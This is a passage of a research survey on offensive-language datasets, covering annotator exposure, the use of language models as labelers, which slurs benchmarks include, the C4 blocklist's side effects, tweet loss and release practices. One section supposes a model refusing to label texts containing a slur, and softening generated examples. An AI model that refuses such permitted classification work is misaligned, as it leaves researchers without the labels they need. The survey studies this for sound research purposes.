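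Disputed texts are often the most informative. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied annotator disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset. They found that 42.6 percent of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A model they trained on majority labels correctly classified about 80 percent of the posts where annotators agreed, but only about 58 percent of those where they disagreed. A dataset with one label per text would hide this weakness, as would one that collected three labels but published only the majority's choice. In the second case, two of the three annotators would have read the abuse for little benefit.

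### Models as substitutes for annotators

Replacing annotators with language models seems to offer the best protection, since models can label text without distress. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to label 53,622 comments from a French forum. The team accepted a comment as harmless if the model labeled it harmless or gave it a toxicity score of 3 or less out of 10. About 90 percent of the comments met these criteria, and a native French speaker labeled the rest.

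Delaval and colleagues describe the remaining comments as the difficult ones, but the rule sent the annotator everything the model considered clearly toxic as well as the doubtful cases. About one comment in twenty in the finished dataset is toxic, and a person must have read every toxic comment, since the model could only clear comments as harmless. The annotator was spared about 48,000 mostly harmless comments, while roughly half of the 5,400 that remained were toxic. This saved a lot of time but hardly reduced exposure to abuse, and it removed the harmless comments that would have provided some relief. The work also fell mainly on one person, whereas *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) advises teams to share difficult material among several people.

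Reversing the rule would protect the annotator better. The model could then label the obvious abuse and send people only the borderline comments. But Delaval and colleagues trusted the model when it labeled a comment harmless because it tended to call too many comments toxic. In a check on 500 comments, its harmless labels matched human judgments almost perfectly. Its toxic labels were less reliable, and under the reversed rule nobody would notice if it mistook a quoted or reclaimed slur for abuse.

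The gap between models and people also depends on the material. GPT-4o-mini classified 87 percent of the comments in a balanced French test set correctly, close to the roughly 90 percent agreement between two human annotators. The systems that Chance and Chang tested were unreliable on reclaimed slurs. A team could reasonably use a model to sort forum comments and still need people to judge uses of the n-word.

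It is less clear how often current models refuse to label abuse. OpenAI's written policy allows its models to classify offensive text that a user supplies, so refusals should be uncommon if the models follow it. Even a low rate could matter if the refusals are concentrated on certain words. Suppose a model labels 9,800 of 10,000 texts and refuses the 200 that contain the n-word. The team could report a 98 percent completion rate but would have no labels for the word it most wanted to study. Reporting refusals separately for each word would reveal the problem.

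Models are probably worse substitutes for people who write offensive examples. The same OpenAI policy forbids generating slurs against protected groups, and a model that softens its examples may produce a test without slurs. A team can avoid this by having one person write a few sentences with a blank, such as "The letter called him a ___", and using a program to fill the blank with each word from a list. This still requires someone to list the slurs, but it spares people weeks of inventing abuse.

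### Whether protecting annotators improves the labels

Many designers think that protecting workers is compatible with collecting good data. One told Qian and colleagues that workers gave more short, vague answers when the warning had been inadequate. Another believed that warnings and support improved data quality in the long run. A distressed annotator might well skim a post and choose the first plausible label. But the designers were reporting their impressions, and workers also write short answers when they are bored or badly paid.

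Some limits that protect annotators also benefit the data. *SOLD* (2022), a dataset of offensive language in Sinhala, limited each annotator to 10 percent of the labels to reduce bias, which also spread the reading across at least ten people. Swain and colleagues achieved high agreement between annotators with their cap of 50 memes a day, but they had no group without a cap for comparison. They also told annotators to follow fixed definitions strictly, which would raise agreement by itself.

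Testing daily caps directly would not be difficult. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of the same hate speech labeling task and examined how the differences affected models trained on the labels. A team could similarly compare daily caps by randomly assigning annotators to 50, 200 or 400 texts a day, asking about their well-being, and repeating some early texts near the end. If people at 400 a day changed their answers much more often than people at 50, the slower schedule would be easier to justify to a funder. The team would also need to follow up with everyone who quit, since those who stayed might be the ones the texts bothered least.

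## Which words enter the tests

Limits on what annotators read affect how they label offensive text, but researchers choose the test words earlier, and that choice restricts every later step. A team that never gives a chatbot the n-word cannot learn whether the chatbot would transcribe the word when it appears in a landlord's letter. A word's absence is weak evidence that anybody found it too offensive to test, because researchers also leave out words that are rare, ambiguous or new, and many start from a list that somebody else made for another purpose.

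### Where the words come from

Many teams begin with an existing word list. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 73 used keywords or hashtags to find text, sometimes along with other methods. Such a search misses hate speech that doesn't contain the listed words. Wang and colleagues cite antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often accuse Jews of controlling the world without using a slur.

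A keyword search also brings in a lot of text that isn't hateful. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 dataset whose makers searched Twitter for keywords from Hatebase, a website where the public logs hateful terms, and then sampled tweets from the users they found. Annotators labeled 5.8 percent of the tweets hateful and 77.4 percent offensive but not hateful.

HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and its slurs come mostly from Hatebase. For six of the seven groups it covers, Röttger and colleagues chose the three slurs that Hatebase users had logged most often, or two where the third was much rarer. Hatebase had no category for immigrants, so they chose two slurs themselves. The full list has 18 slurs, including the n-word.

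A crowdsourced log is skewed toward words that many people recognize and report. Suppose 50 slurs target a group, and three of them account for 80 percent of uses. A test with those three would cover most of the abuse that a moderation system encounters but only 6 percent of the words. That makes sense for testing moderation but is less useful for finding out whether a chatbot will transcribe an obscure insult from 1931.

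Dictionaries cover rare words better. For their study of how a chatbot paraphrases offensive text, Ferrara and colleagues had linguists collect 599 expressions from three slang dictionaries and an online LGBT lexicon. Two of the dictionaries date from 1990 and 1999, so recent slang had to come from the other two sources. The team then searched a large collection of web text for up to 45 sentences containing each expression. It found 23,347 sentences, about 3,600 fewer than the maximum, so some expressions had fewer than 45 usable examples. When choosing sentences for people to label, the team sampled evenly across expressions so that common words did not crowd out rare ones.

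Community members can supply terms that outsiders would not think of. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *I'm sorry to hear that* to build HolisticBias, a dataset that tests how models respond to descriptions of people, such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." They brainstormed descriptions, used software to suggest related words, and then asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups described, to comment and add terms. The list still depends on who takes part, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that many terms are missing.

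A model can also write the test sentences. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. For each group, they gave the model example sentences and had it generate similar ones. Most of the examples they chose contained no slurs or swear words, so the model reproduced this gap on a much larger scale, with 98.2 percent of its statements containing none either.

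Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *SweEval*, compiled their own list of 25 common swear words in each of eight languages and consulted native speakers about how severe each word was. They inserted every word into each of 109 English prompts, such as a request for an angry complaint about a broken kitchen appliance, which gave 2,725 prompts per language.

### Six resources compared

The table compares these five resources with the *IYKYK* dataset of reclaimed slurs.

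| Resource | Number of words | Languages | Most severe words included | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues | 18 slurs, five reclaimed slurs (four of them also among the 18), and some profanity | English | The n-word and the anti-gay f-word | Leaves out slurs that Hatebase users logged less often |
| HolisticBias, by Smith and colleagues | 594 descriptions of people | US English | Insults such as "trailer trash", but no "outright slurs" | Blocklists can catch slurs more easily |
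| ToxiGen, by Hartvigsen and colleagues | No fixed list; 274,186 statements | English | Slurs or swear words in about 1.8 percent of statements | Other datasets contain too little implicit hate |
| SweEval, by Patel and colleagues | 25 swear words per language, 200 in all | English, Spanish, French, German, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Gujarati | Sexual insults, including Hindi ones about incest | Covers common swear words; leaves out many less-studied languages |
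| *IYKYK*, by Chance and colleagues | Three slurs in 300 posts | English | The n-word and the anti-gay f-word | Covers communities the team cares about; other slurs exist for each |
| Lexicon by Ferrara and colleagues | 599 expressions, from mild to severe | English | Racial, homophobic and transphobic slurs | Aims to cover race, gender identity and sexual orientation |

The size of a list is a poor guide to how well it covers slurs. HolisticBias has 594 terms, including eight invented words, such as "blicket", that show how models handle unfamiliar language. But it is less useful for studying severe slurs than the three words in *IYKYK*. Lists also differ on which words count as slurs. HolisticBias includes "queer" as an ordinary identity term, whereas HateCheck includes it as one of its three slurs for gay people.

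HateCheck shows that authors can redact a slur in print and still test it. Many of its sentences come from templates with placeholders, such as "You are just a [SLUR] to me." The team replaced each placeholder with real slurs before giving the sentences to a classifier, and only in the paper did it replace each slur's first vowel with an asterisk. The final version has 144 sentences that express hate with a slur, an average of eight per slur, and another 81 with reclaimed slurs.

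Röttger et al. and Smith et al. both print their full lists in an appendix, so readers can check which words are missing. Researchers who follow WOAH's advice against long keyword lists would need to put their lists in a data file instead.

### Reasons for leaving words out

None of the reasons in the table is that a word was too offensive to test. HolisticBias comes closest, because Smith and colleagues exclude slurs as a class. Their stated reason is that developers can run a blocklist alongside a model, and a blocklist can catch slurs more easily than subtler language. It would be unfair to assume that their real reason was discomfort.

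The technical reason for excluding slurs is still open to question. Smith and colleagues include outdated or disliked terms, such as "handicapped", because people may type them into prompts and because they appear in models' training data. Both reasons apply to slurs as well. A blocklist that stops the n-word would also prevent a historian from getting an exact transcription of the landlord's letter. Excluding slurs makes sense for a company that wants a chatbot never to produce them, but it leaves open how the model itself handles them.

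ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate because classifiers often miss it and because it is hard to collect. One of its examples is a sentence claiming that a group has been bred to be good at sports and entertainment but little else. A classifier that mostly detects slurs could easily miss this sentence, and a test full of slurs would not reveal that weakness.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also compare ToxiGen with ten earlier datasets. In two large Twitter collections, only 26.1 and 30.2 percent of the posts contained no slurs or swear words. In each of the other eight datasets, the share was above 70 percent. These higher shares don't necessarily contradict the claim that implicit hate is scarce, because the measure apparently counts harmless posts as well as hateful ones. In one of the eight, 92.2 percent of posts had no slurs or swear words, but only 11.3 percent of posts were hateful.

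Ambiguity is another reason to leave out a word or a kind of sentence. Röttger and colleagues kept only tests with a clear correct answer. They left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They also had five annotators check every sentence, and for 22 sentences fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They dropped these and all the others from the same templates, 173 sentences in total. Removing whole templates kept the test balanced, since otherwise it might have lost more sentences containing one group's slurs than another's.

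Some of the words in Chance and colleagues' study were ambiguous. Some posts with the b-word were about actual dogs, and others used it as a verb meaning to complain. Some posts with the f-word were about cigarettes, which British and Australian speakers call by a shorter form of the word. Annotators left 11.7 percent of the required answers blank for the b-word, 3.8 percent for the f-word and 0.6 percent for the n-word. Ambiguity cannot explain all the blanks, because at least one annotator also avoided posts with other slurs. But a team that wanted clean data would have a practical reason to choose the n-word over the b-word, while a norm against severe words would favor the b-word.

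Many lists lack new slang because they predate it. Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck in November and December 2020, so it cannot contain a slur coined in 2024. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not reflect changing norms about swearing. Smith and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by inviting other researchers to add terms to HolisticBias, but this works only if people keep contributing.

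When researchers reuse a resource, they inherit its omissions. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls HolisticBias a foundational resource for evaluating fairness. A team that adopts HolisticBias unchanged will test no outright slurs, even if the team has no objection to testing them. Readers of that team's paper may not learn of the exclusion unless they check the appendix of the 2022 HolisticBias paper.

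The *IYKYK* posts also include older material. Chance and Chang report that 146 of the 300 came directly from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, an earlier dataset of sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. Only two came from ToxiGen, as one would expect from a dataset with so few slurs. DynaHate supplied 65 of the 100 b-word posts but 32 of the f-word posts, so a difference in how a model handles the two words could partly reflect a difference between invented sentences and real tweets.

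Chance and colleagues narrowed their material further by choosing posts that an automated classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. Posts with scores in between, which may include some of the hardest cases, were less likely to reach the annotators.

### The blocklist behind C4

Developers also use word lists to filter the text that language models learn from. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web pages from April 2019 used to train models such as Google's T5. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". They wanted to remove "offensive language", so the reason here was clearly a content norm.

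Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with a version made with every filter except the blocklist. They trace the list to a search engine, which used it to keep bad words out of automatic suggestions. Mistakes matter little there, because a user who doesn't get a suggestion can finish typing, but in a training corpus a single match removes the whole page. "Sex" is on the list, so a clinic's page about safe sex would be removed. If the landlord used a listed spelling of the n-word, a page containing his letter and the historian's commentary would be removed too.

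The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8 percent. But the number of tokens (roughly, words) fell from 198 billion to 156 billion, or by about 21 percent. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This difference is expected when a single match removes a page, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

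Much of the removed text was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31 percent of the pages. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some pages in these clusters may still have been hateful or obscene, so removing the other 69 percent was not necessarily a mistake in every case.

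Among the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues examined, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. When they read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of text the makers wanted to remove, but the rest included discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships. A model needs such text to learn about gay people's lives outside pornography.

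The filter also removed some dialects much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a page's dialect from its vocabulary. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may be less reliable on web pages. It may also treat some listed words, such as the reclaimed form of the n-word, as signs of African American English, in which case part of the difference would come from how dialect was measured.

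After filtering, only 0.07 percent of the corpus was classed as African American English. The removal rate implies that the share beforehand was about 0.11 percent, so the blocklist worsened a shortage that mostly existed already. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

### Recent audits of training filters

Later audits have found similar side effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers filter harmful text, then tested the methods. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data, which a developer would miss by measuring only the reduction in harmful text.

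*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open training corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. It also tests automated filters on web pages, social media posts, hip hop lyrics and dialogues. Some of the pages come from RedPajama-v2, a web collection that includes ready-made filter results so developers can decide which pages to drop. This is better than deleting pages outright, because a later team can change the filtering rule without collecting the text again.

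In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training filters and three guardrails, which screen a model's output while people use it. They used web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin, and annotated 500 of them by hand. The systems' decisions were strongly associated with the presence of blocklisted words. Yet the systems often missed explicit hate speech or private information, and they flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans too often.

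This doesn't prove that all seven systems contain a word list, because a classifier can learn to react to the same words if they are common in the toxic examples it trains on. For the historian the effect is similar, because a quoted slur can trigger either kind of filter whatever the page is about. If the same kind of system screens both the training data and the chatbot's answers, the model will see fewer careful quotations of slurs and have less chance to produce one.

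Outside researchers can audit only the filters they can run. The largest AI companies may use private filters that are better or worse, so these findings may not apply to every current chatbot.

### Coverage across languages

English is by far the most common language in the research Wang and colleagues surveyed, ahead of Italian and German. Datasets that mix languages within a sentence also consistently include English. Wang and colleagues found no clear decline in English's share over time, though they note that an earlier survey with a different search method did.

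Of the six resources in the table, only SweEval covers other languages. It includes 25 words from each language, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal coverage. Patel and colleagues point out that one Hindi insult has at least three regional forms, and that Hindi speakers online also write swear words in Latin letters. A list with only one spelling of each word will miss the others. SweEval therefore includes the words of the four Indian languages in both Latin letters and their usual scripts.

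But the sentences around the swear words remain in English. An English email with one Hindi insult is a realistic test for an Indian office where people mix the two languages, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an email entirely in Hindi.

Translating an English test creates different gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten languages and still tests hate that uses slurs and profanity, but it drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that resemble slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare languages on the same tests, but it also excludes reclaimed slurs in languages that do have equivalents. A search for equivalents would also miss any reclaimed word that doesn't correspond to an English slur.

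*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) translates selected sentences from HolisticBias because the original cannot show how bias varies between languages. The English list excludes outright slurs, so the translations will lack them too unless someone adds them separately for each language.

Researchers might also be more willing to use severe words in a language they don't feel strongly about. Published papers offer some evidence of this, since Nozza and Hovy found that authors mostly left foreign profanity unstarred. *SweEval*, for example, prints severe Hindi and Bengali insults in full. But at least one of its authors works in India, so distance from the language is not an obvious explanation. The authors may have wanted readers to see the exact words they tested.

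HateCheck is a partial counterexample. Its lead author, who wrote most of the test sentences, is not a native English speaker, yet the paper censors every slur and swear word with asterisks. However, he had lived in English-speaking countries for more than five years and worked with English hate speech, so he may have had much the same sense of the words as a native speaker.

Printing habits are weak evidence about which words researchers choose to test. None of these resources shows that a team accepted a severe word in one language and rejected an equally severe one in another. To look for such a difference, researchers could ask native speakers to rate every word in several multilingual tests on a single scale of offensiveness. They would also need ratings for common words that the tests leave out. If the strongest words in the English lists were regularly milder than those in the Hindi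 or Italian lists, looser norms for foreign words would be a plausible explanation, but the researchers would still have to ask the authors why they left out stronger English words.

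## How offensive-language datasets are released

A team that tests ten chatbots on the landlord's letter must also decide what to release to other researchers. Publishing the letter, the prompt and all the answers lets anyone check whether the team counted a softened slur as a faithful transcription, while publishing only percentages means readers have to trust its count. Most datasets of offensive language fall somewhere between full publication and percentages alone. Teams withhold text to protect people, but also because a platform's terms or copyright law leave them little choice.

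### What each form of release allows

| What the team releases | Whom this protects | What a second team can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Nobody in particular | Repeat the study, relabel the text and test new models |
| Post identifiers and labels | People who later delete their posts | Repeat the study on the posts that are still online |
| Masked text | Readers, and people whose names the team masks | Study the rest of each sentence, but not how a model handles the hidden words |
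| Full text for approved applicants | The people quoted, and possible victims of misuse | Repeat the study, as long as somebody still answers applications |
| Labels and scores without text | The people quoted, and copyright owners | Recalculate the statistics, but not check the labels |
| Nothing | Anyone the data could harm, and the team itself | Collect new data |

Releasing the full text of posts is best for replication but worst for privacy, even if the team removes user names. *‘Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?’* (2021), a position paper on responsible data use, points out that longer excerpts are almost impossible to anonymize because a web search can lead back to the author. As a compromise, Founta and colleagues, who built a widely used dataset of about 100,000 tweets in 2018, put the text and the identifiers in separate files. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study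 on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, recommend this approach because the text survives when a tweet disappears. But this also means that people who delete an abusive tweet they regret cannot remove it from the file.

How much masking affects replication depends on what a research team masks. Replacing user names with "[USER]" rarely matters, but replacing every slur in a set of chatbot test prompts with "[SLUR]" would prevent anyone from rerunning the test. Numbered placeholders, such as "[SLUR_07]", would fix this if the team also released a key. People who opened the main file would see no slurs, and other researchers could use the key to restore the exact prompts in seconds.

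Some teams release their data without the text. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) published identifiers, labels, classifier scores and removal records for 540,000 tweets. Another team could recalculate their removal rates without reading the tweets, but it would need the text to check whether the annotators had mistaken quotations of hate speech for hate speech itself. Kaur and colleagues released the labels, times and video links for their Punjabi song segments without lyrics, audio or video. Their reason was copyright, which would also have been a problem for songs with no offensive content.

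Wang and colleagues name four hate speech datasets in their survey that the makers withheld for fear of misuse, and three whose use the makers restricted. One of the four is a collection of 35,000 tweets on online harassment. Evans and colleagues used this collection and describe it as available on request, so "withheld" sometimes means only that researchers have to ask. They printed slurs from open datasets but declined to print examples from those available only on request. Restricting access to a dataset can therefore also limit what readers of later papers see.

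Many researchers do not release their datasets. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) examined 50 analyses of tweet text published in leading political science journals. For 60 percent of them, researchers had shared neither the text nor the identifiers of the tweets. Only 30 percent of the articles dealt with sensitive content, so offensive language cannot explain most of the unshared data.

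### How identifier-only release works

Every tweet has a unique number. Twitter's terms long prevented researchers from publishing the text of the tweets they had collected but allowed them to publish these numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first team downloads tweets, and annotators label them.
2. The team publishes a list of the tweets' numbers with a label beside each, such as "hateful", and leaves out the text.
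3. A second team sends the numbers to the platform's developer interface, which returns the text of each tweet that is still public. Researchers call this step hydration.
4. The second team matches the texts to the labels and drops every number that returned nothing.

A tweet ID returns nothing if the author has deleted the tweet, closed the account or made it private, or if the platform has removed the tweet or suspended the account. Researchers who use the dataset later can therefore retrieve fewer tweets, even though the published file hasn't changed.

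Releasing a dataset as tweet ID numbers instead of text gives people who post some control, since deleting a tweet keeps it out of every later copy. But according to the position paper on data use, it also makes anonymization impossible, because the ID leads to the author for as long as the tweet is online. People who leave their tweets up therefore get less protection than they would from a text file without names.

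Unlike text files, identifiers also let a second team look up the conversation around a tweet. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, did this with the Founta dataset. They found 8,018 tweets with at least one earlier message in the thread and had people label them with and without that context. Annotators considered 18 percent of the tweets abusive without the earlier messages and 10 percent with them. Read in context, "I'm fucking hanging up now" was a joke between two people about a phone call.

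### How much hate speech corpora have lost

Evans and colleagues tried to retrieve 127,491 tweets from datasets of hate speech and sexism, and 45.6 percent were unavailable. Of the missing tweets, 47 percent were gone because users had deleted the tweet or their account, 43 percent came from suspended accounts, and 10 percent were private.

Other datasets have lost less. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimated that about 25 percent of its own tweets were no longer retrievable. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) found 81.4 percent of tweets still available in a large collection on general events. Age explains part of the variation, since older datasets have had longer to lose tweets.

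The best-documented case is a corpus of 16,907 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 as a list of identifiers. When Klubička and Fernández retrieved the tweets in May 2017 for *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), the corpus was nearly complete. By the time of *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019), almost all the racist tweets were no longer available.

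| Label | Original | Klubička and Fernández | *Neural Word Decomposition Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 1,970 | 1,942 (99%) | 17 (1%) |
| Sexist | 3,378 | 3,126 (93%) | 2,914 (86%) |
| Neither | 11,559 | 11,104 (96%) | 8,239 (71%) |

Two later papers also found that few of the racist tweets were still available. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports 6, and Evans and colleagues found 12. Of the 1,958 they could not retrieve, 1,920 came from suspended accounts.

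The cause seems to be that very few people wrote the racist tweets. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) used a version of the corpus that still had 1,939 of them and traced them all to 5 of its 1,875 authors. The sexist tweets came from 527 authors. Suspending a few accounts could therefore quickly remove the racist tweets, but the sexist ones were spread too widely for that.

Lost tweets can distort a corpus even when its overall class balance changes little. In the 2019 version, the share of hateful tweets had fallen only from 32 to 26 percent, but racist tweets had fallen from over a third of the hateful ones to less than 1 percent. A classifier trained on this version would learn almost nothing about racist language, though its makers might still call it a hate speech detector. Evans and colleagues noticed the problem, dropped the remaining racist tweets and used the corpus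 only to study sexism.

### Whether hateful posts vanish faster

Some evidence suggests that hateful tweets disappear faster than harmless ones, so a dataset that loses tweets may also end up with a smaller share of hateful ones. When Menini and colleagues retrieved the Founta dataset in August and September 2019, they could still get 39 percent of the abusive tweets and 55 percent of the others. The abusive share of the dataset had dropped from 32 to 25 percent.

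Küpfer found a wider gap between whole datasets. In May 2023, an average of 36 percent of tweets were still available in six datasets on sensitive subjects, compared with 78 percent in ten others. In a set of 215,923 violent tweets about the 2020 US election, only 16 percent were left by November 2022. When Küpfer repeated the original study with the remaining tweets, the results differed significantly. The set ends two days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Twitter suspended tens of thousands of accounts soon afterward, so this loss may be unusually severe.

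In some datasets, the more offensive tweets survived at higher rates. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, 86 percent of the sexist tweets were still available at the 2019 retrieval, compared with 71 percent of the harmless ones. Evans and colleagues also retrieved a dataset that separates hostile sexism, such as insults, from benevolent sexism, such as condescending compliments. About 80 percent of the hostile tweets were still there, against 33 percent of the benevolent ones. Many of the benevolent tweets were retweets, which disappear when somebody deletes the original. Of the 2,411 benevolent tweets that survived, only 631 were distinct.

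Tonneau and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they started from a representative sample instead of a corpus built by searching for hate. They used tweets that other researchers had collected about ten minutes after posting on a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. By then, 20.4 percent of the hateful tweets were gone. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than non-hateful tweets, depending on which factors the team controlled for. The differences for scams and adult content were 29 and 17 points. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, though the team had too few examples to detect a small difference.

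These findings are compatible. Across Twitter as a whole, hateful tweets were barely more likely than others to vanish within five months, but researchers collect tweets by searching for slurs or following known offenders. A few prolific accounts can therefore supply much of a corpus, and the platform may suspend those accounts over the following years. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that suspensions accounted for 54 percent of missing tweets across datasets on many topics. Suspensions were more common in several controversial datasets, but the link between suspension rates and overall losses was not statistically significant.

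When tweets in a released dataset become unavailable, the class balance can shift in either direction, and a team reusing the dataset cannot correct for this with a standard formula. It can count the remaining tweets under each label and report how many authors wrote them. The original team can help by publishing the number of authors per label when it releases the dataset. Doing so would have exposed the weakness of the Waseem and Hovy corpus before any tweets were lost.

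Researchers who collect tweets as they are posted can capture them before moderators remove any. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (2019) gathered 150,000 tweets with images this way. A team that searches a month later misses whatever the platform has already removed, and its published list of tweet identifiers won't show that anything is missing.

### Withdrawn and filtered image datasets

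Researchers sometimes withdraw a dataset because of the words in it. By 2008, researchers at MIT and New York University had built the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images by automatically searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and using each noun as a label. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported that the labels included the n-word and other slurs. The makers apologized, took the dataset offline and asked people to delete their copies. They explained that nobody could reliably remove the offensive images by hand, because there were too many and, at 32 pixels wide, they were too small to recognize.

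That is a good reason to distrust the images but a weaker reason to abandon the labels, since a program could have checked them against a list of slurs and deleted the matches in minutes. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier use. Researchers went on using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular benchmarks made up of images from the same collection.

The makers of ImageNet, another large collection of labeled images, filtered it instead. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and judged 1,593 unsafe because the labels were offensive or sensitive. Removing these categories also removed about 600,000 images. The paper gives examples of offensive labels by printing each category's WordNet number and a description such as "racial slur" in place of the word. Readers who need the word can look up the number. Unlike social media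 posts released only as identifiers, WordNet entries don't disappear when someone closes an account.

### Gated conversations and red-team transcripts

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, restricts access to only part of WildChat (2024), a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Anyone can download the conversations that automated moderation tools did not flag as toxic. Researchers who want the rest have to apply and explain why they need them. The institute kept this arrangement when it released a larger version in 2025.

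The arrangement keeps most of the data open, but it relies on what the tools classify as toxic. If a historian had asked ChatGPT to transcribe the landlord's letter, the tools could easily have flagged the conversation because of the slur. A team with only the public part would then find few such requests and might conclude that people rarely make them. Anyone who studies how chatbots handle slurs needs the gated part and should say which part they used.

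Anthropic faced a similar decision in 2022 over transcripts of people deliberately trying to make its models misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) explains that other developers could use the transcripts to make models safer, but somebody could also use them to train a more harmful model. The team decided that the benefits outweighed the risks and published 38,961 attacks. It acknowledged that it had made the decision largely alone and would have preferred a neutral forum for discussing such questions.

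Its reasoning covered harmful requests in general, including requests for help with crimes. The case for publishing is easier to make when the only harm is an offensive word, because a transcript in which a chatbot writes the n-word teaches a malicious reader nothing new, but working instructions for a crime might teach them something.

### A keyword list released with a warning

Koch and colleagues compiled 1,530 search terms to find YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The terms are in English, local languages and mixtures of the two. An AI model suggested additional terms, and three reviewers per country corrected the lists. As a compromise, the team plans to release the lists with documentation and a content warning, but without user names, direct links or other identifiers from the comments.

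This protects the people who wrote the comments and still lets a second team check which words the search could have missed. This check matters because only 776 of the 1,530 terms appeared in the comments the first team collected. Someone with only the paper could not tell whether the other 754 were rare slurs, misspellings or ordinary words that nobody used. The lists also contain pronouns and supportive phrases, so a team that wanted to test slurs would have to select them.

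For a list of offensive words, a warning and documentation are probably enough. Somebody could misuse the list, for instance to find insults that moderators in Nigeria don't yet recognize, but people who write abuse usually know the local insults already, and moderators from elsewhere often don't.

### What to release from a chatbot test

Releasing the test with the landlord's letter carries less risk than releasing a collection of recent tweets. The landlord is presumably dead, so privacy is a minor concern, and the slur is already well known. The larger risk is that developers may train new models on the prompts if the team posts them openly, which would contaminate the test. A password-protected file with the password printed beside it would keep out most automated crawlers and barely inconvenience researchers.

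Training on collections of real posts also creates a privacy risk. According to the position paper on data use, language models can memorize training texts. If a model repeats a memorized post word for word, a web search could identify the author. Gating is more useful here than a warning, which a crawler would ignore.

The chatbots' answers need preserving even more than the prompts do, because a second team can retype a prompt but cannot repeat the test on a model that the company has replaced. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 responses to harmful requests from 16 models to study how the models refuse. One of the models, Claude Opus 3, was already so old that they needed Anthropic's permission to use it. They are releasing their data with content warnings and documentation, so others will be able to recheck the labels after more of the models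 are retired.

### Limits set by platforms and prices

Datasets sometimes omit text because of platform rules rather than researchers' reluctance to print offensive words. *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) also released only tweet identifiers, because Twitter's terms required this for all tweets, offensive or not. Researchers who published the text anyway risked breaking those terms, a problem that conference ethics reviewers have also raised.

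Price also limits access to these datasets. Twitter gave academics access to its full archive until June 2023, when it ended the program in that form, and researchers now have to pay to retrieve tweets. A poorly funded team may therefore be unable to use a dataset even when most of its tweets are still online. Twitter's decisions affect about half of the hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, because 70 of them drew on the platform.

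Researchers who withhold text should state which of these reasons applies, because the remedies differ. If they feared misuse, another researcher can apply for access or offer safeguards. If the platform's terms were the obstacle, they may be unable to share the text even if they want to, and a second team may do better to collect new posts than to pay for what is left of an old dataset.

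## What studies of word avoidance in models have found

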